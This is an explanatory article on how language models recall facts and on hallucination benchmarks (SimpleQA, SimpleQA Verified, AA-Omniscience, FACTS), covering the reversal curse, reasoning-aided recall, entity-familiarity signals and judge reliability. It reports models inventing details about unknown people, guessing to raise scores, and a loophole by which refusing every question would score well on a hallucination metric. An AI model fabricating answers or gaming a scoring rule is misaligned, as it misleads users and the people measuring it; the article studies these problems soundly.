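The choice of facts matters more for everyday use. Calderon and his co-authors deliberately looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, drawn from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training. A discontinued machine part or a local planning rule may appear in very few documents, or in none that a developer collected. WikiProfile is no evidence that models encode 95% of facts like these. For obscure professional facts, missing knowledge may still be the main problem, and a search would then help more than thinking.

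### Rare facts

Even within Wikipedia, models do worse on obscure subjects, and most of the difference is in recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. All the leading models showed a similar pattern. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text, and the researchers expect a better measure to show a larger gap.

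The singleton theorem of Kalai and his co-authors concerns facts that the training text left out, while the WikiProfile results concern facts that the model evidently learned. A model can get an obscure question wrong because it never saw the fact or because it fails to recall it, and only the first problem calls for more training text.

### Reversed questions

Models also have trouble when a question reverses the order of the text they learned from. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their experiment used invented celebrities, so that a model could not have seen the facts before (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). For some of them, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description,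 the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

The same failure occurs with facts about real people. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) recounts that GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but gave a false answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

The training method is one cause. Learning to predict the mother's name after the son's gives a model no direct practice in predicting the son's name after the mother's. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text does not solve the problem, because a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, however much text a developer collects (Zipf's law). They trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. In *Breaking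 the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a different way and raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50%.

A reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact can answer it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always produce such a question. For example, the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films may have premiered there too, so WikiProfile's reverse question also names the director, Paola Cortellesi.

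With this precaution, the leading models still do worse on reverse questions, but only when they have to produce the answer. In the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a Google Research post about the benchmark, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse is a recall problem and that models store the link in both directions.

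The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A multiple-choice question gives the model the band's name, so the model can go from "Love and Money" to Bobby Paterson, the direction in which it learned the fact, and may never need the reverse link. This would also help to explain why recognising an answer is easier than producing one. To produce the name, a model has to find it among all the names it has stored, with only the question as a cue, whereas to recognise it the model has to compare just four options, each of which is a further cue. If so, a model might be able to check an answer that it could not have produced.

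### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but do not directly know. For facts they do not encode, Calderon and Yona give the figure as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The second range fits their data better, since GPT-5-mini's results work out at about 19%. The gains are largest where direct recall is weakest. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

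This is surprising, because naming a band's bassist requires no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues think the main benefit of thinking is easier access to stored facts, though they can't fully rule out inference from related ones. The models trained to think also became more consistently right. More varied answers would not explain that, though they could make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, produced at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often.

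In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. They replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation a model performs as it produces more text. But very long filler made results worse, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

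Reasoning also seems to help by recalling related facts, which make the missing one easier to recall. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from that list, except the one that contained the answer. The model still answered correctly, but when it was given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

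However, the related facts may be false. On the same version of SimpleQA, answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of this difference arises because hard questions cause more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They estimate that keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, though this would require checking each fact with a web search. The experiments cover only short answers, so extra reasoning may not have the same effect on long answers with citations.

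*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, models do not reason as well as they could when recalling stored facts, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better.

### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

A model that fails to recall a fact can abstain instead of stating a falsehood. Whether it abstains seems to depend partly on how familiar the name in the question is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate signals. In Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, they found one signal that responds to names the model can recall facts about and another that responds to names it can't. The first was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and the second for the invented *20 Angry Men*. The same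 two signals also distinguished known from unknown basketball players, songs and cities.

The signals affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller chat version of Gemma 2 refused almost every question about obscure subjects and even one about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" signal, it made up details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These interventions were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in two larger models.

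The "unknown" signal also interferes with recall. The model's attention heads collect facts about a name and carry them to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the signal made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was familiar.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a signal for known names switches off this default. Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer them about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, Claude fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

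This can also go wrong without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the name can still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. But if the account is broadly right, recall failures are especially likely to produce false statements. A model that has stored facts about a band probably also recognises the band's name, which could switch off the refusal even when the model can't retrieve the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues did not look inside their models, so this link is a conjecture.

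A signal for whether a particular answer is right would be more useful but is harder to find. The best one Ferrando and colleagues found in a small Gemma chat model scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy in four small Polish models, using famous, obscure and invented names. The models' internal activity was recorded before they answered. Even in the smallest model, this activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet that model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest model described only 19. The grading was strict and penalised answers that hit the length limit, but under more lenient grading the counts were still only 6 and 33.

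The models almost never acted on the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply. Claude's response to the Batkin question suggests that training can teach a model to abstain when a name is unfamiliar. But that would do little to prevent errors about the famous athletes, because the models recognised their names and still got the facts wrong.

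## Short-answer tests of memory and guessing

In a closed-book test, a model must answer short factual questions without documents or a search tool, and each reply is compared with a reference answer. Accuracy alone treats a false answer the same as "I don't know", so the main tests use different methods to distinguish the two, and the choice of method affects which model ranks first.

### SimpleQA

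OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and it soon became the industry's standard test of this kind. Wei and colleagues had human annotators write the questions. A typical one asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time and that people could have found by the end of 2023. For example, an annotator could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right.

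Annotators screened out easy questions using four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one of the models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions and made the test more informative about small models. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

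To estimate how many faults remained, the researchers had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions. A ChatGPT grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader was wrong in 15 cases, and that in 13 the annotator had misread a source or given only part of the answer. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions, so the researchers put the test's error rate at around 3%. For instance, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. An error rate of 3% hardly matters for a model that gets 43% of the questions right, but it could account for more than half of the apparent mistakes of a model that gets 95% right.

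A ChatGPT model also grades the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does advice to look it up online. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, because the addition contradicts the answer even though it is hedged. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

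They then combined the grades into one number, the F-score. Suppose a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right. Its share correct overall is $C/N$, and its share correct among attempted questions is $C/A$. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N+A}.$$

The F-score gives a little credit for abstaining, because abstaining keeps $A$ down. One more guess adds 1 to $A$ and, with probability $q$, adds 1 to $C$, so it raises the expected score whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$. OpenAI's o1-preview had an F-score of 44.8%, so any guess with more than about a 22% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

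The F-score can also hide large differences in behaviour. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had similar scores, 8.2% and 8.6%, but Haiku answered 19.6% of the questions wrongly and left most of the rest unanswered, while GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% wrongly. Adam Kalai, who later proposed stated penalties for wrong answers, had pointed out the weakness of the F-score to OpenAI's researchers. They mention a fixed penalty as an alternative without the loophole but did not adopt it as their main score.

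Models consistently overstated their confidence when they gave it as a percentage. How often a model gave the same answer to a repeated question was a better measure of confidence, and for o1-preview it roughly matched how often the answer was right.

### SimpleQA Verified

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google published a smaller version, SimpleQA Verified, because the original had too many similar questions and some wrong answers. For example, 119 of its questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers suspect that the annotators' incentives led them to write many questions of the same type. They cut the set down in stages:

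| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

The check for ambiguous and conflicting answers removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. Stricter rules explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Haas and colleagues had preferred, in earlier steps, questions that three leading models all failed. Good models will tend to "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong, so choosing hard questions probably also collects faulty ones.

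The new version also changed the grading. OpenAI's rule required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. For example, Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018, and the old grader marked a model wrong for answering 2,111,532. The new version accepts answers within about 5% for very large numbers and about 1% for medium-sized ones, but still requires an exact match for small counts. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

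These repairs made the test easier. The F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the best model, rose from 54.0% before the check for conflicting answers to 58.4% after the new number ranges. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which lowered the same model's score to 55.6%.

In these first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 50.9%. Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of the questions right, but it declined to answer 64.5% of them. Models given tools score almost perfectly, so Haas and colleagues recommend the benchmark only as a test of memory.

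Claude Opus 4's low accuracy could reflect ignorance or caution. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the test itself, had the same difficulty interpreting other models' scores. According to its page on *SimpleQA Verified* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when it received only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added a short instruction that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. It chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models. Across the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

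Telling models to guess allows a fairer comparison of what they can recall, because cautious models no longer score lower for declining questions they could have answered. But it removes almost all information about abstention, so the scores are a poor measure of how well models avoid stating falsehoods. The instruction also shows how much abstention depends on the prompt. A model that declines four questions in five may answer nearly all of them when told to guess.

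Epoch AI also suspects that the training data of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was contaminated with the test questions or their answers. Anyone can download SimpleQA, so it could end up in any developer's training data, even by accident.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure recall and abstention together. In its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company blames earlier tests for encouraging models to attempt every question. The company released 600 of the 6,000 questions and kept the rest private, which limits contamination.

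The questions in *AA-Omniscience* cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose these domains because they account for 44% of US wages and because people working in them increasingly use language models. The questions are less like trivia than those in SimpleQA. For example, one asks which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop".

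An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and revised or discarded weak ones. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when someone last modified the documentation for Python 3.13, because the answer concerned the source document instead of the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the final set difficult. They say they aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

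The model under test receives no tools or documents. The prompt is to give just the answer, with a note that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, which is close to the opposite of Epoch AI's instruction. Another model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

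Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The test reports three measures:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Net Score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis originally called the Net Score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so a model that gives equal numbers of each scores 0. This is the confidence-target rule with a threshold of 50%, although the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

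The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of a model's answers are false. It means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it answered 70% wrongly, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the others. If accuracy and hallucination rate are written as fractions $A$ and $H$, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is $H(1-A)$, so

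$$\text{Net Score} = 100 \times \big[A - H(1-A)\big].$$

### Knowledge and abstention move separately

Only three of the 36 models in the first results had a Net Score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 had higher accuracy. The table compares some of these models with two that Anthropic released in 2026. Its figures come from Jackson and colleagues, the launch announcement and a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the formulas and rounded.

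| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 | 43 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a higher Net Score, because it usually abstained when it couldn't answer correctly.

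Fable 5.1 got 1.8 more questions right per 100 than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong, so its Net Score stayed the same. It had learned a little more, or recalled it better, and it answered more often, attempting 93.4% of the questions according to Artificial Analysis. The new version therefore looks better than Fable 5 on accuracy but worse on hallucination rate.

Between November 2025 and September 2026, the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67%. The most accurate model at the start, Grok 4, gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the most accurate at the end, Fable 5.1, gave about 24. Yet Fable 5.1 has the higher hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. By this measure, Fable 5.1 is more likely than Grok 4 to guess when it doesn't have the right answer, but that happens on far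 fewer questions, so a user asking these questions would get fewer false answers.

A model that knows more can also abstain less without giving fewer false answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% on an earlier results page by Artificial Analysis. Its Net Score was 33, seven points below that of Fable 5 in a June 2026 post by Artificial Analysis (2026). These figures imply about 22 wrong answers and 23 abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 got 12 more right than Gemini 3.1 Pro but about as many wrong, so on balance its extra right answers replaced abstentions and partial answers.

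Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 23 abstentions and partial answers in Artificial Analysis' test, but declined only 2% of questions in Epoch AI's. The questions differ, and Artificial Analysis' total includes partial answers, but the prompt may also explain some of the gap, since Artificial Analysis tells models that it is better to admit ignorance.

Jackson and colleagues also found that, among models whose developers publish the weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some models that did well on the company's overall index, which averages many tests, still had poor Net Scores because they guessed so much. Rankings also varied by subject. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

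Differences of a few points between dates deserve less weight. Fable 5 had a Net Score of 40 in June 2026, but the September figures work out to 43. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. The company found that this change and similar ones to two other tests moved most models by less than a point on its overall index, but it may well explain the three-point difference here. The Fable scores also partly reflect another model. In the June tests, a safety mechanism sent flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across all the company's index tests.

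### The current version and its leaders

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025 and questions that had become too easy to separate good models from each other. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or contained errors.

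Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores on version 1.1 aren't directly comparable with those in the table above. The company again published some of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average and correlated at 0.991. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest contamination.

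In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Fable 5.2 also holds second and third place on both measures when run with less reasoning effort. On the last results page before version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Fable 5.1 had 43. The two versions of the test use different questions, but most models scored lower on version 1.1, so easier questions probably don't explain such a large lead.

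Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated by subtracting its Net Score from its accuracy. These are among the 21 questions it fails to answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is around 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, because it abstains or gives a partial answer on nearly every question it doesn't answer correctly.

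It is useful to ask how accurate a model with Carbon's hallucination rate would have to be to equal Fable 5.2's Net Score. Setting $A - 0.04(1-A)$ equal to 0.67 gives an accuracy of about 68%. Per 100 questions, the two models would compare like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net Score | Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |
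| Hypothetical cautious model | 68 | 1 | 31 | 67 | 64 |

(The cautious model's figures are rounded, but the scores use the unrounded ones.) The Net Score rates these two models equally, but most users would prefer one to the other. Someone who checks every answer would probably choose Fable 5.2, which gives 11 more right answers. For someone looking up drug doses, its 12 false answers, compared with the cautious model's one, would be a serious drawback. With a penalty of 3 points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 75%, the cautious model scores far higher.

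The cautious model is hypothetical, and Carbon can't be quite as knowledgeable. Carbon is not in the top three on version 1.1, where the third-highest Net Score is 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%.

### What the scores leave out

None of these tests measures how often models err in everyday use, because their makers chose hard questions. The December results therefore don't show that Fable 5.2 gives false answers to one in eight of the questions people ask it. Even the memory test FACTS Parametric, which starts from questions that interest many users according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps only those that are still hard for models. Developers can use such tests to compare models, but estimating how often people receive false answers requires a sample of the questions they actually ask.

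A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing anything. If it declined every question, it would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a Net Score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models of November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but add that no model came close to refusing everything. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

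Still, some very small models have had among the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, just before version 1.1, and LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest on the current version, 8%. Both appear from their names to have one or two billion weights. Accuracy tends to rise with size, so they presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and decline to answer most of them.

The same loophole affects the company's Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A model that declined every question would get none of the 10% but all of the 5%. Jackson and colleagues have suggested halving the Net Score's penalty for wrong answers, so that a model that answers everything and gets half right would score 25. A model that refused everything would then rank lower, but the change would also encourage guessing,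 because answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeded one in three.

The hallucination rate is supposed to show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but not every wrong answer is a guess. The model may be confident in a false answer, or may have stored the right one and failed to recall it, and the test cannot distinguish these cases. Some wrong answers are also only slightly wrong. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" counts as incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library.

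Jackson and colleagues also warn that GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all the original questions, so the wording may favour models from the same family. The questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries, so a model's score may not predict its accuracy on Brazilian tax law or on questions in Hindi.

The largest omission in these tests is long answers. Every answer in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience is a name, a number or a short phrase, but people often ask models for explanations and summaries that contain dozens of claims. Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to short answers to make grading manageable, and left open whether a model that does well on it also writes accurate long replies.

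## Tests of long answers, supplied documents and web search

A long answer may contain dozens of statements, most of them true and a few false, so instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, testers usually break it into atomic claims, statements that a checker can judge one at a time. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about where she was born, when she was born and how many prizes she won. One language model extracts the claims. Another, the judge model, searches for evidence on each claim and decides whether the evidence supports it. The result is the percentage of claims that passed or failed. Developers can use the same steps to correct an answer before anyone reads it.

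### SAFE and its snippets

The standard version of this procedure is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which appeared in 2024 with LongFact, a test of long answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model first rewrites the answer as claims that make sense without the surrounding text. For each claim, it writes a Google query, then bases each further query on the results so far. After five queries, it decides whether the results support the claim.

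SAFE's weakness is that its search service returns only snippets, a few lines from each page. If the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long paper, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it. In one case, an answer cited a review article on leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, for the claim that they could contribute to a rare particle decay. The snippets showed only that the article was a general review of leptoquarks, so SAFE rejected the claim. A judge that opened the article found the supporting passage.

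SAFE works well for facts that encyclopedias cover, and LongFact's questions are mostly about subjects of this sort. As a result, models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, even without web search. With search, GPT-5 also answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum. Newer tests therefore use harder questions, or require models to work from particular documents, images or search results.

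### Google's FACTS suite

Google released the FACTS suite in December 2025. It has four parts, which differ in what the model can use to answer:

| Part | Questions | What the model works from | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1,719 | A supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Multimodal | 1,522 | An image and the model's own knowledge | A model using a checklist written by people |
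| Parametric | 2,104 | The model's own knowledge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Search | 1,884 | A web search tool | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the grounding part, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request that needs a long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. For example, one document describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and what they mean for current window cleaners. Each judge decides whether the document supports every claim in the reply that needs support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. A reply can also fail for being too vague. For example, a summary of wind power's advantages and disadvantages could fail if it said only that wind power is clean and renewable but has some challenges.

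A single unsupported claim fails the whole reply, so the score is much lower than the share of claims that are supported. If a reply makes 30 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being supported, the chance that all 30 are supported is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. A model could therefore have a grounding score of 74% even if only one in a hundred of its claims is unsupported.

For the multimodal part, people wrote a list of essential and non-essential facts for each image. A reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One request was to describe a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet. The model's reply covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's name as white text inside the mural. The name is in black text below the mural.

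The other two parts use short answers. For the parametric part, Google kept only questions that five open models had all failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply three times, and the score is the average. In the search part, every model uses the Brave search engine, and most questions need several steps. One is to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). Google removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

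Each part has a public and a private set of questions, and a model's accuracy on the part is the average over both. The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies. These are some of the launch results in *The FACTS Leaderboard*:

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
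| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro led overall, but it scored five points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. Its lead over that model comes entirely from the parametric and search parts. Each grounding score has a margin of error of about two points, so chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the drop. The new model may be worse at keeping to a document, or the judging may be biased. Google used two judges because models tend to favour their own outputs, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may also favour its close relative Gemini 2.5 Pro.

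Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* overstates the number of false answers when it interprets the 68.8 as meaning that even the best AI gets facts wrong roughly a third of the time on these tasks. The score counts "I don't know" and vague replies the same as falsehoods. In the parametric part, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and declined 1.4%, which leaves about 22% wrong. GPT-5 mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it declined 67.6%, so it got only about 16% wrong. About half of the answers it gave were wrong, but it stated fewer falsehoods overall than Gemini 3 Pro. By the AAAI panel's definition of factuality, that makes GPT-5 mini the more factual of the two, despite its lower score.

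The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the search part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored ten points lower than Gemini 3 Pro but got slightly fewer questions wrong, about 10% compared with 12%, because it declined to answer more often.

Another concern is that Google's own model came first on a test that Google built. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the questions and left the private sets and the testing to Kaggle, a data-science platform. Google also owns Kaggle, so this protects against leaks more than against bias. The test's design is more reassuring, because Google used open models to choose the hard parametric questions, and a mixed panel of judge models from Google, OpenAI and xAI ranked the models on that part in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. In the search part, some filters removed questions that Gemini models could answer, which probably made the test harder for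 Google's models than for others.

### How much the judges change the score

Google tested possible grounding judges on 320 replies that people had already rated. About 79% of the replies were grounded, which works out to 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published precision and recall of each judge are enough to work out how many replies it got right. This table compares the three judges of the original 2024 test, using the original instructions, with the two current ones, using the revised instructions:

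| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught (of 68) | Grounded replies wrongly failed (of 252) | Share of all replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The current judges are better at catching ungrounded replies, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses about half of them, and GPT-5 wrongly fails more than a quarter of the grounded ones. A judge that passed every reply would match human ratings more often than either model, but it would catch no errors. Google chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded replies, on which such a judge would have scored badly.

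On average, the old judges passed 86% of these replies and the current judges passed 70%, so changing the judges lowered the score by 16 points on the same text. This helps explain why the grounding scores seem to have fallen over time. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the original test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first with 83.6%, a higher score than any model reached when the full suite launched a year later. The published margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for mistakes by the judges.

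The multimodal judge found 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but when it reported a contradiction, people agreed only 63% of the time. Low multimodal scores may therefore partly reflect false alarms.

Scores on Kaggle's public board have risen since it launched. In March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 85.6% and on parametric knowledge with 78.9%. Each score was about two points above the best on the same test at launch. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reportedly scored 78.1 overall, about nine points above Gemini 3 Pro's score when the board launched.

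The November and launch scores are only roughly comparable. Almost half of the questions have been public since December 2025, so newer models may have trained on some of them. The search part depends on Brave's results, which change as web pages change. A change of judge could also shift the scores by more than nine points, as it did for grounding. The newer models are probably better, but nine points is not a reliable estimate of how much.

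### HalluHard

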